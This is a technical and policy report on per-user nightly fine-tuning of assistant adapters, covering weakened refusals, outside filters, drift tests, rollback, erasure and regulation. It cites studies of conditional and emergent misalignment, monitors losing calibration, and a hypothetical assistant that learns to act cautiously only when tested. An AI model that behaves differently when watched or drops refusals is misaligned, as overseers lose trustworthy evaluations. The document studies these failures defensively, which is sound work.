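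SafeAnchor would be difficult to run for a million people. Identifying the safety directions took about 12 minutes per round on two Nvidia A100 processors, and testing took another 5 minutes. The example service's nightly training takes about 3 seconds per user. Running SafeAnchor as published for every user would need around 570,000 processor-hours a night, compared with under 900 for the training itself. The provider could recalculate the directions once a month or share them between users, but nobody has shown that this works. SafeAnchor was also tested over only three rounds of training, far fewer than the 365 that a nightly service would run in a year.

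A simpler restriction is based on the finding that refusals depend on an answer's opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues designed a training objective that penalises large changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens, and report that it makes safeguards last longer under fine-tuning. It is more practical for nightly use because it needs no map of the weights. But the penalty would also make it harder for a personal assistant to learn how its user likes answers to begin.

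Drake and Eberstadt's results show that a restriction on training can increase the misalignment it is meant to prevent. When they pushed a model away from the harmful persona during training on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 percent, and the increase held up in three runs. They think the persona was only one part of how the model had learned the task, so blocking it made the model rely on other, equally harmful parts. By contrast, inoculation, in which the training prompt openly asks for the bad behaviour so that the model needn't adopt it as a general trait, cut misalignment from training on insecure code from 4.75 percent to zero.

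### Tamper-resistant base models

If the base model's safeguards were sturdier, the provider wouldn't have to protect every adapter separately. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, to teach it to stop partway. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes training in stages, which suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as the standard method over the whole answer, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens, where ordinary safeguards have faded. This should help against someone who forces the opening of an answer, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would survive a year of nightly training.

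Other methods try to make the model itself resistant to fine-tuning. Vaccine trains the base model so that small disturbances barely change its internal representations, and RepNoise tries to erase the representations that harmful answers depend on. Xiangyu Qi and other researchers retested RepNoise and a similar method, TAR, in late 2024 and found that modest changes to the fine-tuning set-up defeated both. Providers shouldn't rely on a method's claimed tamper resistance until independent researchers have tried to break it.

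### Filters outside the weights

A filter is a separate model that reads the user's request, the copy's answer, or both, and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. Nightly training changes only the adapter, so it doesn't weaken the filter. The filter also covers all the causes of weakening described above, because it can block a dangerous answer regardless of why the copy produced it.

Filters have become fairly accurate. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Constitutional Classifiers cut the success rate of attacks on a Claude model from 86 to 4.4 percent in automated tests. The system refused an additional 0.38 percent of ordinary requests and used 23.7 percent more computing. If the example service's users each sent 20 requests a day, that would mean 76,000 more wrongly refused requests daily.

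The provider can reduce the effect of those errors by sending flagged requests to the base model, with the adapter unloaded, instead of blocking them. The base model still has the safeguards the provider tested, and it can answer a nurse's question about overdoses normally, though without the nurse's preferred style. The paper on cross-domain preferences also recommends a non-personalised fallback.

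This arrangement works only if the filter is never trained on personal data. If a provider adjusted it in response to users' complaints about refusals, which it might, the filter would face the same pressure as the copy. The filter also has to run where the user can't switch it off. The owner of a phone or home computer controls any filter running on it, so training locally improves privacy but loses this protection.

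The example service could afford to add safety examples to each night's data and run an outside filter, and each measure covers some of the other's failures. Neither does much to reduce flattery. If a copy generates a reply praising its user's reckless investment as a brilliant idea, a filter for weapons, malware or self-harm would not flag the reply.

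## Detecting a weakened copy and rolling it back

The example service changes a million models every night, so the results of the provider's pre-launch safety tests soon no longer apply to the models its users have. Safety examples and an outside filter limit the damage, but some copies will still weaken, and the provider has to find and restore them.

### Testing an update before release

A cautious provider treats each night's adapter as a candidate. It trains the candidate into a new file while the user's current adapter stays in use, and then follows four steps:

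1. Give the candidate a fixed set of prompts and compare its answers with the base model's.
2. If the results are within limits set in advance, release the candidate. If not, hold it and leave the current adapter running.
3. Investigate a held candidate by repeating the test with new prompts, then search the checkpoints and the training log for the night when the change began.
4. Restore or repair the copy, and test the result again before anyone uses it.

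When an update is held, the user's model loses one day's learning. The next night's training must start from the adapter in use, because a candidate trained on top of the held update would have the same fault.

The prompts should include harmful requests, innocent questions, questions that invite flattery, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, show why the last kind matters. They trained rank-16 adapters on the same four attention matrices as the example service. The tasks were completing code, summarising German text and answering science questions, one after another. Averaged over all six task orders, Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.8 to 33.5 percent, and Mistral-7B's rose from 52.1 to 68.7 percent. Llama's rate of refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 72.4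 to 12.3 percent. A user would experience fewer such refusals as an improvement, so the provider can't rely on complaints to reveal weakened safeguards.

The provider also can't approve a type of data once and stop testing. After Llama was trained on science questions, 10.4 percent of its answers were harmful when that training came first, but an average of 47.7 percent were harmful when it came last.

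### What a fixed reference set can reveal

Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, tested a monitoring method that needs no graded answers. For each of three models with about a billion weights, they trained one rank-8 adapter on three tasks in a row, using 500 examples per task. The tasks were classifying central bank statements, answering science questions and doing arithmetic. After each task they saved a checkpoint, tested it on all three tasks, and ran it on a fixed reference set of prompts that never appeared in training.

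For each reference prompt, they measured how far the checkpoint's next-token probabilities had moved from the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence described earlier. The table shows the results for two of the models, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Task just learned | Score on that task, before and after | Average score on all three tasks | Divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
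| Gemma 3 1B | Bank statements | 22%, 55% | 52% | 3.02 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Science | 66%, 66% | 44% | 3.68 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Arithmetic | 34%, 14% | 32% | 8.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | Bank statements | 25%, 53% | 52% | 0.47 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | Science | 66%, 80% | 61% | 0.37 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | Arithmetic | 49%, 38% | 59% | 3.27 |

Gemma's divergence was already six times Qwen's after the first round, and by the end of the second its score on bank statements had dropped by 24 points. Its results on the current task were good after the first round and gave no cause for concern after the second. Retesting the old task would also have revealed the drop, but a personal assistant has no test for what it learned about its user last month, whereas the same reference set can be used for every copy.

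The divergence is not a direct measure of harm. Qwen ended training further from its base model than Gemma was after one task, yet it still scored better than it had before training. Across 18 checkpoints, higher divergence went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.68), but when Paula and colleagues reversed the order of the tasks, the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. They conclude that the measure isn't ready to set thresholds for intervention, and they didn't test refusals. The example service would have to calibrate its own threshold, using copies whose safeguards it had tested thoroughly.

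Tests on larger models give some reason to think this is worth doing. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, had developers declare in advance which inputs an update was supposed to affect, then counted changed decisions on all other inputs. Across 256 trained variants of models with up to 72 billion weights, variants that diverged more from the old model on those other inputs also tended to change more decisions there (a rank correlation of 0.94). Average scores missed many of these changes. After medical and legal updates, accuracy outside the declared subject moved by at most 1.3 points, while 7 to 13 percent of the answers there switched between right and wrong.

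Those results come mainly from multiple-choice questions. In open-ended chat, grouping the requests differently changed the substance of 11 to 21 percent of an unchanged model's answers, and no update could pass the test. For an assistant, comparing probabilities or rates of unsafe answers therefore makes more sense than counting how many replies differ.

A provider might be able to check an adapter by inspecting its file instead of prompting the model. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports that statistics of the weights perfectly separated healthy adapters from adapters trained to be less harmless, less helpful or less inclined to refuse. This would take very little compute as a first check. However, the researchers had created each fault on purpose, and in one comparison the confidence interval ran from the worst possible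 score to the best, which suggests very few test cases.

Monitors that read a model's internal activity need checking too. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that such monitors lost their calibration when researchers updated the model with adapters but left the monitors unchanged. The error was larger after 25 training steps than after 100 or 400, so a provider can't assume that a small nightly update won't affect the monitor, although each result comes from a single training run. Some of the training conversations also contained the test prompts. To avoid this problem, the example service should keep its own test conversations out of the nightly source data.

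### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a healthy copy gives unsafe answers to 1 percent of the harmful prompts, and the provider wants to catch a copy that has reached 3 percent. It accepts a 0.1 percent chance of failing a healthy copy and wants a 90 percent chance of catching a weakened one. The usual approximation for the number of prompts is

*n* = [(3.09 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 1.28 × √(0.03 × 0.97)) / (0.03 − 0.01)]² ≈ 690,

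where 3.09 and 1.28 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the two error rates. That is about 700 prompts per copy. An exact calculation gives about 825, because unsafe answers come in whole numbers, but 700 will do for planning.

Testing a million copies this way produces 700 million answers and about 1,000 false alarms per round. At 150 tokens for each prompt and answer, a round would take nearly 1,200 processor-hours, compared with under 900 for the nightly training. This estimate uses the speed assumed earlier for training, which text generation rarely reaches. Another model then has to grade the answers. If the provider repeated the test every night, a copy that stayed healthy would have a 31 percent chance of failing at least once a year.

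False alarms can also outnumber correct ones. If 1,000 of the million copies have weakened, the test catches about 900 of them and wrongly fails 999 others. Retesting every failure with 700 new prompts takes only 1.3 million more answers and leaves about one false alarm. The retest also wrongly clears about 90 of the weakened copies, so the provider should soon run another test on any copy that failed the first test but passed the second.

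Large changes take far fewer prompts to detect. By the same formula, 23 prompts would be enough to distinguish Llama's original 5.8 percent from the 33.5 percent reported in the study by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado.

### Staged testing and slow drift

A sequential test uses this difference by stopping as soon as the result is clear. The provider keeps a score for each copy, starting at zero. An unsafe answer adds log(0.03/0.01), or 1.10, and a safe answer subtracts log(0.99/0.97), or 0.02. The copy fails if its score reaches 6.8 and passes if it falls to −2.3, limits that correspond to the error rates above. A copy with no unsafe answers passes after 113 prompts, while one that answers a third of harmful requests fails after about 20. Healthy copies need about 250 prompts on average, which cuts the round from 700 million answers to 250 million. Usama and Qadir also use tests designed for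 continuous monitoring, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test and stopping at the first failure produces too many false alarms.

The example service could measure every copy's divergence on 200 reference prompts each night. This takes under half a second per copy because the copy doesn't have to generate any text. The service could run the sequential test on each copy once a week, and immediately on any copy whose divergence jumps. People would read the failed answers only from copies that also fail the retest. A copy that collapses the day after its weekly test could still go unnoticed for six days if its divergence doesn't jump, so the filter outside the weights remains necessary.

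A gradual decline is harder to catch if the provider compares each update only with the one before. If a copy's rate of unsafe answers rises by 0.02 percentage points a night, it will go from 1 to 3 percent in 100 nights, but detecting any single night's change, such as 1.00 to 1.02 percent, would take nearly 5 million prompts. The provider should therefore always compare updates with the base model, or with the adapter that passed the last full test.

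Limits on single updates don't prevent large changes from building up over many updates. Usama and Qadir combine the limits for successive updates into a limit on total drift, and tested this over four updates. If each update may change 5 percent of decisions, four can change at most 20 percent, which is still a useful limit. After 20 nightly updates, the limit reaches 100 percent, so every decision could have changed.

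Fixed prompts can also miss misalignment that appears only on certain subjects. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when a prompt mentioned boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. A copy damaged by a user's medical articles might likewise pass every general test and misbehave only when the conversation turns to medicine. To catch this, the provider could have software write some test prompts about the subjects in each user's recent training data, and store only the scores.

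### Choosing a remedy

Once a copy fails the retest, the provider can unload the adapter in seconds and leave the user with the base model. The provider can then look for a repair that keeps more of the user's personalization.

The quickest fix is to scale the adapter down. The model then uses the weights *W* + *sBA*, where *W* is the original weights, *BA* is the adapter's change to them, and *s* is between 0 and 1. Setting *s* = 0.5 halves the whole change. This weakens the fault, but it also weakens what the adapter has learned about the user's writing style and projects. In tests by Usama and Qadir, moving the weights back towards the old model either left too many unintended changes or removed much of the intended one.

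Restoring a checkpoint returns the copy to a night when it passed its safety tests, but discards everything it has learned since. Retraining without the suspect data removes only what the copy learned from that data. This takes little compute for one adapter, but the provider has to know which data to leave out. If ordinary conversations weakened the safeguards, there is no specific passage to remove, and retraining on the same text will probably produce the same fault.

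In that case the provider can change how it retrains the model. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two ways of using 500 safety examples alongside each 5,000 ordinary ones. The base Mistral model gave harmful answers 52.1 percent of the time and refused 13.0 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Teaching the model the desired answers reduced harmful answers to 1.0 percent but raised these refusals to 66.4 percent. Training it to match the base model's token probabilities on the same examples resulted in 46.7 percent harmful answers and 18.1 percent refusals, both close to the base model's rates. The second method is better for a provider that wants to get back the model it tested, provided that the base model was acceptable.

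Corrective training trains the damaged adapter further on good examples, and it can work quickly. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the rate to 0.5 percent in the same number of steps. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, and some other bad behaviours hadn't fully disappeared after 180 steps. The researchers warn that their result covers only this type of misalignment.

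Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment can survive much longer corrective training. They trained a similar model on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. It then passed the standard questions almost perfectly, but when the prompt asked for answers in the form of computer code, 0.41 percent were misaligned, about ten times the rate without that cue. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The corrective training removed most of the problem, but a test of 700 prompts can't reliably detect a rate this low, so the provider couldn't easily confirm that a corrected copy was free of misalignment.

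Two newer remedies avoid retraining the user's adapter. *SafeGene* (2026) builds a reusable safety adapter from the differences between healthy and degraded models, then adjusts its strength for each fine-tuned model in the same family. The paper reports far fewer unsafe answers with little loss of accuracy. Vetter and colleagues brought misaligned models almost back to their normal rates of misaligned behavior by shifting a single internal feature while the model ran. This leaves the damaged weights in place, so it is better as a stopgap.

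| Remedy | What the user loses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scale the adapter down | A share of everything the copy has learned | The fault may outlast most of the personalisation |
| Restore a checkpoint | Everything learned since that night | It may contain data the user has since deleted |
| Retrain without suspect data | What those data taught | It needs stored source data and a known cause |
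| Corrective training | Little, if it works | The fault can return in contexts like the original data |
| Return to the base model | All trained personalisation, though a separate memory feature still works | None as far as the adapter's faults are concerned |

If the provider has stored the user's conversations, it is usually best to unload the adapter, retrain it without the suspect data and test the result. Corrective training makes more sense when the provider has no source data to retrain from.

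### When the healthy checkpoint contains deleted data

A checkpoint is useful for rollback because it preserves what the copy had learned by a given night, which may include something the user has since asked the provider to erase. Deleting the checkpoint fulfils the request but may remove the last version saved before the copy weakened.

Suppose that one user's spring goes as follows:

| Date | Event |
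|---|---|
| 10 March | The user first writes about their divorce, and that night's training includes it. |
| 20 March | The user adds a folder of false medical articles, which damages the copy. |
| 28 March | The user asks the provider to erase the divorce. |
| 2 April | The copy fails a safety test, and a search of the checkpoints traces the damage to 20 March. |

If the provider has deleted nothing, it holds 30 checkpoints on 2 April, from the nights of 3 March to 1 April. The latest one that isn't weakened is from 19 March, but it includes what the model learned about the divorce. The latest one with neither problem is from 9 March, and restoring it would discard more than three weeks of learning.

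If the provider keeps only seven checkpoints, old data disappear quickly without anyone having to search for them. But on 2 April the oldest checkpoint is from 26 March and was saved after the damage, so the provider has no healthy checkpoint to restore. A provider that keeps so few checkpoints therefore needs another way to recover.

**Replaying deletions on restore.** The provider could keep all 30 checkpoints, record the deletion request, and apply it only if it restores one. Regulators are familiar with this approach from ordinary back-ups. An inspection form from the Danish authority, Datatilsynet's *Spørgeskema om procedurer for sletning i forbindelse med behandling af personoplysninger*, asks organisations how they stop deleted data returning when they reload a back-up, and how they protect the deletion logs they must rerun afterwards. Rerunning the log on a restored database removes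 the same rows again, but a checkpoint has no rows to remove. The EDPB mentions organisations that overwrite personal data in back-ups with random characters. That is equally impossible here, because nobody can say which of the checkpoint's 13.6 million numbers hold the information about the divorce.

This policy would also keep information about the divorce in stored weights until 26 April, when the last affected checkpoint expires. In the UK, the ICO's *Right to erasure* allows a delay if the organisation puts the back-up "beyond use" and only holds it until the scheduled overwrite. This reasoning hardly covers a checkpoint kept for rollback, because the checkpoint is there to be used. It fits an offline disaster back-up much better.

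**Rebuilding from permitted source data.** On 28 March the provider deletes the checkpoints from 10 March onwards, loads the one from 9 March, and repeats the later nights' training without the divorce data, saving a new checkpoint for each night. On 2 April it can load the rebuilt checkpoint for 19 March and repeat the training since then without the medical folder. The user loses only the training on the divorce and the false articles. The two rebuilds together take less than two minutes of computing.

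*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) shows that such a rebuild can be exact. The system logs the order of the training examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, then repeats the training with each deleted example replaced by a blank that has no effect. On a model with 2.8 billion weights, the result matched a separately run reference in every number. An auditor could therefore repeat a rebuild and check that the two files are identical. The provider has to keep the log from the start, and the tests covered only single processors with fixed software.

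Exact replay also needs the optimiser state from the same night as the checkpoint, but the example service stores only the latest state. Keeping all 30 would add about 3 GB per user, so it is more practical to reset the optimiser at the start of each night's training, as Paula and colleagues did between tasks.

Scattered data make replay slower. If the user mentioned the divorce on *m* random occasions, the provider can expect to repeat a share of roughly

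*m* / (*m* + 1)

of the training, which is half for one mention and 95 percent for 20. This hardly matters for an adapter that costs about $1 to retrain completely. For a shared model it can remove the saving altogether. When Abdullah X deleted a random 5 percent of the examples, the replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

The replay log lists what the user deleted, so it needs keyed codes in place of identifiers, as the signed training log does. The provider should also avoid keeping a damaged checkpoint as evidence of what went wrong if it contains deleted data. The test prompts, scores and failed answers are usually enough evidence, once someone has checked that the answers don't mention the divorce.

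For users who allow storage, the best policy is to rebuild and keep about a week of checkpoints, because an older version can always be recreated. Users who refuse storage depend on the checkpoints, so the provider has good reason to keep 30 for them. Even then, after the request of 28 March, the provider could not lawfully restore any version later than 9 March.

### Notice and appeal

Even with retests, some of the users whose copies the provider rolls back will have done nothing unusual, and some of their copies will have been healthy. The notice shouldn't imply misuse. For the example above, it could read:

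"On 2 April your personal model failed a safety test because it answered some dangerous requests that it should refuse. This can happen through normal use. You are using our standard model while we rebuild yours. We plan to leave out the medical folder you added on 20 March. You can see the test results, object to this or ask for a new test here."

If the repair would permanently delete something, the provider should tell the user beforehand. *Delete and Disclose*, a summary of the EDPB's findings on erasure by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists telling people the consequences of permanent deletion among the good practices that regulators found. The provider should also say which checkpoints it is keeping and when they expire, since the ICO expects organisations to be clear about what happens to data in back-ups.

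A user who appeals should get a retest with new prompts, and a person should read the failed answers. Reading them intrudes less than most audits because the provider wrote the prompts, although the answers may still contain something personal. The user stays on the base model during the appeal. If the provider suspects deliberate misuse, it can withhold the exact prompts but should still give the reason for the rollback.

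Some appeals should succeed. The original Llama-3-8B refused nearly three quarters of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so a nurse's or crime novelist's copy that refuses less may be a better assistant and no less safe. A reviewer can check whether the copy has become more willing to answer only those harmless requests, or harmful ones as well. If it has changed only on the harmless requests, the provider should release the update and correct the test.

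### Copies on users' devices

A provider can build the test and rollback into the device's software, so that they don't depend on the provider reaching a phone that is switched off or a computer whose owner has blocked updates. The device keeps the last adapter that passed, runs the reference prompts after each training session, and returns to the older adapter if the new one fails. It can make the comparison without a second model by switching off the adapter to get the base model's probabilities, as Paula and colleagues did. They leave automatic rollback to future work, along with tests on the compressed models that phones generally use.

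The device can report a pass or a fail without sending any conversations. A user who controls the machine could falsify that report, so the provider shouldn't treat it as proof. The provider can still refuse to sync a failed adapter to the user's other devices or load it on its own servers.

Synchronisation can also undo a deletion. If the user erases information about their divorce on a laptop while their phone is offline, the phone may later upload an adapter that still contains it. Each device should therefore fetch the list of deletions before it exchanges any weights, remove the affected checkpoints and rebuild from what remains. Until every device has confirmed this, the provider can tell the user only that the deletion is complete on the devices that have confirmed it.

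## Who answers for a model that changes after it was approved

A careful provider tests each nightly update and rolls back copies that fail. Legal rules determine whether providers must do this and who is responsible if a changed copy harms someone, but lawmakers mostly wrote those rules for products that stay the same after sale.

### Why approval assumes a fixed model

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) starts from the usual process, in which a company trains a model, freezes its weights, has it tested and releases it. The test report describes the model users get because the weights stay the same. If the model keeps learning from its users, the report soon stops being an accurate description of the model they are using.

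The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then keeps learning for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Users who argue with its refusals usually have legitimate reasons, so it learns to comply when they argue. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them, and constant testing could make this worse if it trains on the tests. These are thought experiments, but the studies of harmless training data described earlier support the concern about weakened refusals.

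Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, argues that AI laboratories are the obvious companies to regulate because they currently know the most about their models and decide what the models can do. If use changes a model, some control over what it can do passes to people who can't run safety tests and may not notice the change.

The example service only partly fits this description. Its users decide what material to give their copies and which answers to reward, but the provider chooses the training method, holds the weights and can test them every night. Wilf-Townsend's concern is more serious for a copy whose training runs on the user's own computer.

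### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers do this assessment themselves.

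A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is substantial if the first assessment didn't foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies.

*Article 43* makes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to these systems don't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the original assessment must have covered the changes. Annex IV requires a detailed description of them and of the technical measures that will keep the system compliant. The European Commission publishes all three texts online.

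A provider can't know in advance what a million people will write, but it can set limits on what their writing may change. For a recruitment version of the example service, the documentation could specify:

- which weights may change, here a rank-16 adapter in the attention part of the model;
- which data the nightly training may use, and what the filter removes first;
- how far accuracy, refusals and differences between demographic groups may move from the base model's results;
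- which tests an update must pass, and what happens if it fails;
- how the provider removes data from a copy or restores a checkpoint.

CERRE lists unlearning among the changes that can alter a system's risks, so an erasure request could raise the question of whether the system needs a new assessment, which the provider may not have planned for.

It is unsettled whether limits like these are specific enough. The Commission was still developing guidelines on substantial modification when CERRE published its analysis in June. CERRE thinks the exception can cover learning from users' feedback, but only within the limits of the original risk assessment. It wants routine updates to stay outside the regime. It suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, but presents this as an option to weigh against its costs. It is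 hard to see how the rule could work without such checks for a service that updates every copy 365 times a year.

An update can also stay within its plan and still cause problems in other programs. CERRE imagines a hospital where one program estimates patients' surgical risk and another uses those estimates to set its alarms. A planned update improves the first program but shifts its scores, and the alarms become less reliable although nobody has changed them. The same could happen if a recruiter's personal copy of a model wrote summaries for a separate program that ranks candidates.

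### Which systems the rules cover, and when

These rules don't apply to the example service because it is a general assistant with no high-risk purpose. It never goes through a conformity assessment, so it has no approved version to compare later ones with. CERRE identifies this as a general problem with systems built for many uses. If a company uses such an assistant to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE finds it unclear whether the same is true when its staff merely ask the assistant to summarise CVs.

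The high-risk rules don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It is separate from the proposed GDPR amendments discussed earlier, and has been in force since July 2026. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties began for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties with fines |
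| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidance on plans for monitoring high-risk systems after release |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules begin for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

A high-risk system already on the market when the rules for it take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption could leave a large gap for systems that learn. The provider of a recruitment assistant launched in November 2027 could argue that nightly training is part of the original design, so the design never changes, however far users' copies drift from the original model. A regulator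 could reply that a year of accumulated changes is significant, but the text doesn't settle which reading is correct.

The European Union's amendments also list the kinds of AI that outside assessors can qualify to examine. One category covers systems that "learn from their environment", but it excludes generative AI. An assessor could therefore qualify to examine language models without applying for the category on learning systems.

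### When an adapter makes someone a model provider

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which include most large language models. Their providers must write technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who has these duties after someone modifies a model.

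If the company that built the base model also trains the adapters, the Commission regards the training of both as the development of one model, and the company must keep its documentation up to date. If another company trains them, it becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

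Suppose another company built the example's base model, and trained its 8 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens. The Commission's approximation is six operations per weight for each token, which gives

6 × 8 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²³ operations,

and a threshold of about 1.3 × 10²³. Training one user's 27 MB adapter for a year takes about 4.6 × 10¹⁷ operations, as calculated earlier. At that rate, a single adapter would reach the threshold after about 278,000 years.

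A million adapters together take 4.6 × 10²³ operations a year, more than training the base model took. They would pass the threshold after about 101 days. If the service neither knew nor could estimate how much computation the base model had taken, the Commission's fallback threshold for a model of this kind would be a third of 10²³ operations, which the adapters would pass in under four weeks.

The adapters should probably count separately. The Commission bases its threshold on the expectation that a model modified with this much computation will change significantly, and training one user's adapter doesn't change anyone else's copy. The answer would be different if the provider merged the adapters or trained a shared one on everybody's conversations, because all that computation would shape a single model. But the threshold is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding. A regulator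 could argue that the service runs one training process, and that a fault in it would reach a million people overnight.

If the adapters were counted together, the service's duties would cover only its own modifications. It would have to document the nightly training and publish a summary of the content used, in this case private conversations.

In either case, the amount of computation used to adapt a model is a poor measure of what can go wrong. Training on a few thousand harmless examples can weaken a copy's refusals, but one adapter would take 278,000 years to reach the computation threshold, so the threshold won't identify such a copy. The threshold may still be a reasonable way to decide who writes the documentation.

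### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets manufacturers get permission in advance for changes to medical software. Its final guidance on how to apply is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact.

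Once the FDA has authorised the device with its plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Other changes may still require a new application. The law firm Knobbe Martens points out that the FDA's guidance isn't legally binding.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles in photographs, and wants to retrain it every three months on pictures from new clinics. Its plan would describe the retraining, the test photographs, the lowest acceptable detection rate and any risk that training on the new pictures could make the software worse for some skin tones. The company could then send hospitals any retrained version that passes the test. The plan wouldn't cover a version that also recommends treatment.

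The provider of a personal assistant could use the same approach, getting permission for a procedure and its limits instead of for one fixed version. But the mole detector does one task, doctors can check its answers, and its maker tests four versions a year. The example service produces a million versions a night, and people use them for almost anything. It can set limits on refusals or on bias in a particular task, but no test covers everything its users might ask.

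The FDA also reviews the plan before the product goes on sale. But a European provider that assesses its own recruitment software would write the limits and then decide whether they were strict enough. Even for medical devices, it is unclear how the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules together treat a device that changes itself after approval, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

### Proposals for controlling drift

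The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests four ways to regulate models that keep learning, and acknowledges that none is fully developed.

A limit on drift would require a retest whenever a model moved too far from the version that passed its tests. The example service can measure this distance with a fixed set of prompts, without reading anyone's messages. But a copy can move a long way by learning its user's style, and a much smaller change can make it stop refusing harmful requests. It would therefore be better for the law to limit the rate of unsafe answers and use distance only to decide which copies to test first.

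Under one proposal, providers would have to keep update logs that record what a model learned after release. This is the easiest proposal to carry out because the logs are small. The logs would also help establish whether the original training or later use caused a particular harm. Because they are sensitive, a regulator should request the log of an affected copy after an incident rather than collect everyone's in advance.

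**Separating fixed parts from adaptable ones.** This approach would fix the parts of a model that make it safe and let the other parts learn. Freezing the base weights, as the example service does, isn't enough, because an adapter can still cancel out the base model's refusals. A filter outside the model comes closer. It adds little privacy risk if it runs on the provider's servers and keeps no record, but it won't catch biased advice.

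Under **continuous certification**, regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time instead of relying on a single approval. Monitoring each copy would be expensive, and Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual models could raise real privacy concerns. Most high-risk uses would also need a new institution, because no outside body certifies them today. A more practical version would certify the training process. Inspectors could test it on copies trained on data from invented users, and the provider could report each month how many real copies failed their tests and how long it took to restore them.

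The Oxford essay also expresses hope that researchers will learn to check directly whether the mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update. It acknowledges that the tools don't exist yet, so a law couldn't sensibly require such checks.

### A case of harm: a biased insurance price

Wilf-Townsend describes a developer that trains its model not to discriminate by race, a software company that adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent whose use gradually makes it discriminate. Wilf-Townsend leaves open who should be liable.

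Suppose the software company is the example service, and in 2028 it sells a version for pricing life insurance, a use on the AI Act's high-risk list. An insurance agent keeps raising the suggested prices for applicants from certain districts, and the agent's copy of the model trains on these corrections. By June it also suggests higher prices for people whose names are common in one ethnic minority. The insurer accepts one of these suggestions, and the applicant pays 400 euros a year too much.

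An auditor can look for the cause with 1,000 pairs of invented applications that differ only in the name. If the name raises the price in 2 percent of pairs with the base model and 19 percent with the personal copy, most of the bias comes from the adapter. If an adapter retrained without the agent's corrections brings the figure back to 2 percent, the corrections caused it. This test also avoids using real people's ethnic data. If invented applications weren't enough, the 2026 amendments would let the provider use such data to detect bias, under strict conditions that include deleting it afterwards.

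A fair division of responsibility would be:

| Party | What it should answer for | What would increase its share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the base model | Accurate information about the model's tests and known weaknesses | The base model already showed the bias |
| Example service | Training on pricing corrections without testing for discrimination | It saw failed tests and released the update anyway |
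| Insurer | The price it charged, and its supervision of the agent | It ignored complaints or warnings |
| Agent | Careless or deliberate corrections | The agent meant to penalise the minority |

The applicant should be able to claim against the insurer, which set the price, without first proving which company's training went wrong. Between the companies, the service should bear most of the cost. It chose to train on corrections, sold the product for a purpose where discrimination was foreseeable, and could have run the name test every night, which the agent had no way to do. Deliberate misuse would shift much of the blame to the agent, but the service would still have to explain why its tests missed a ninefold increase.

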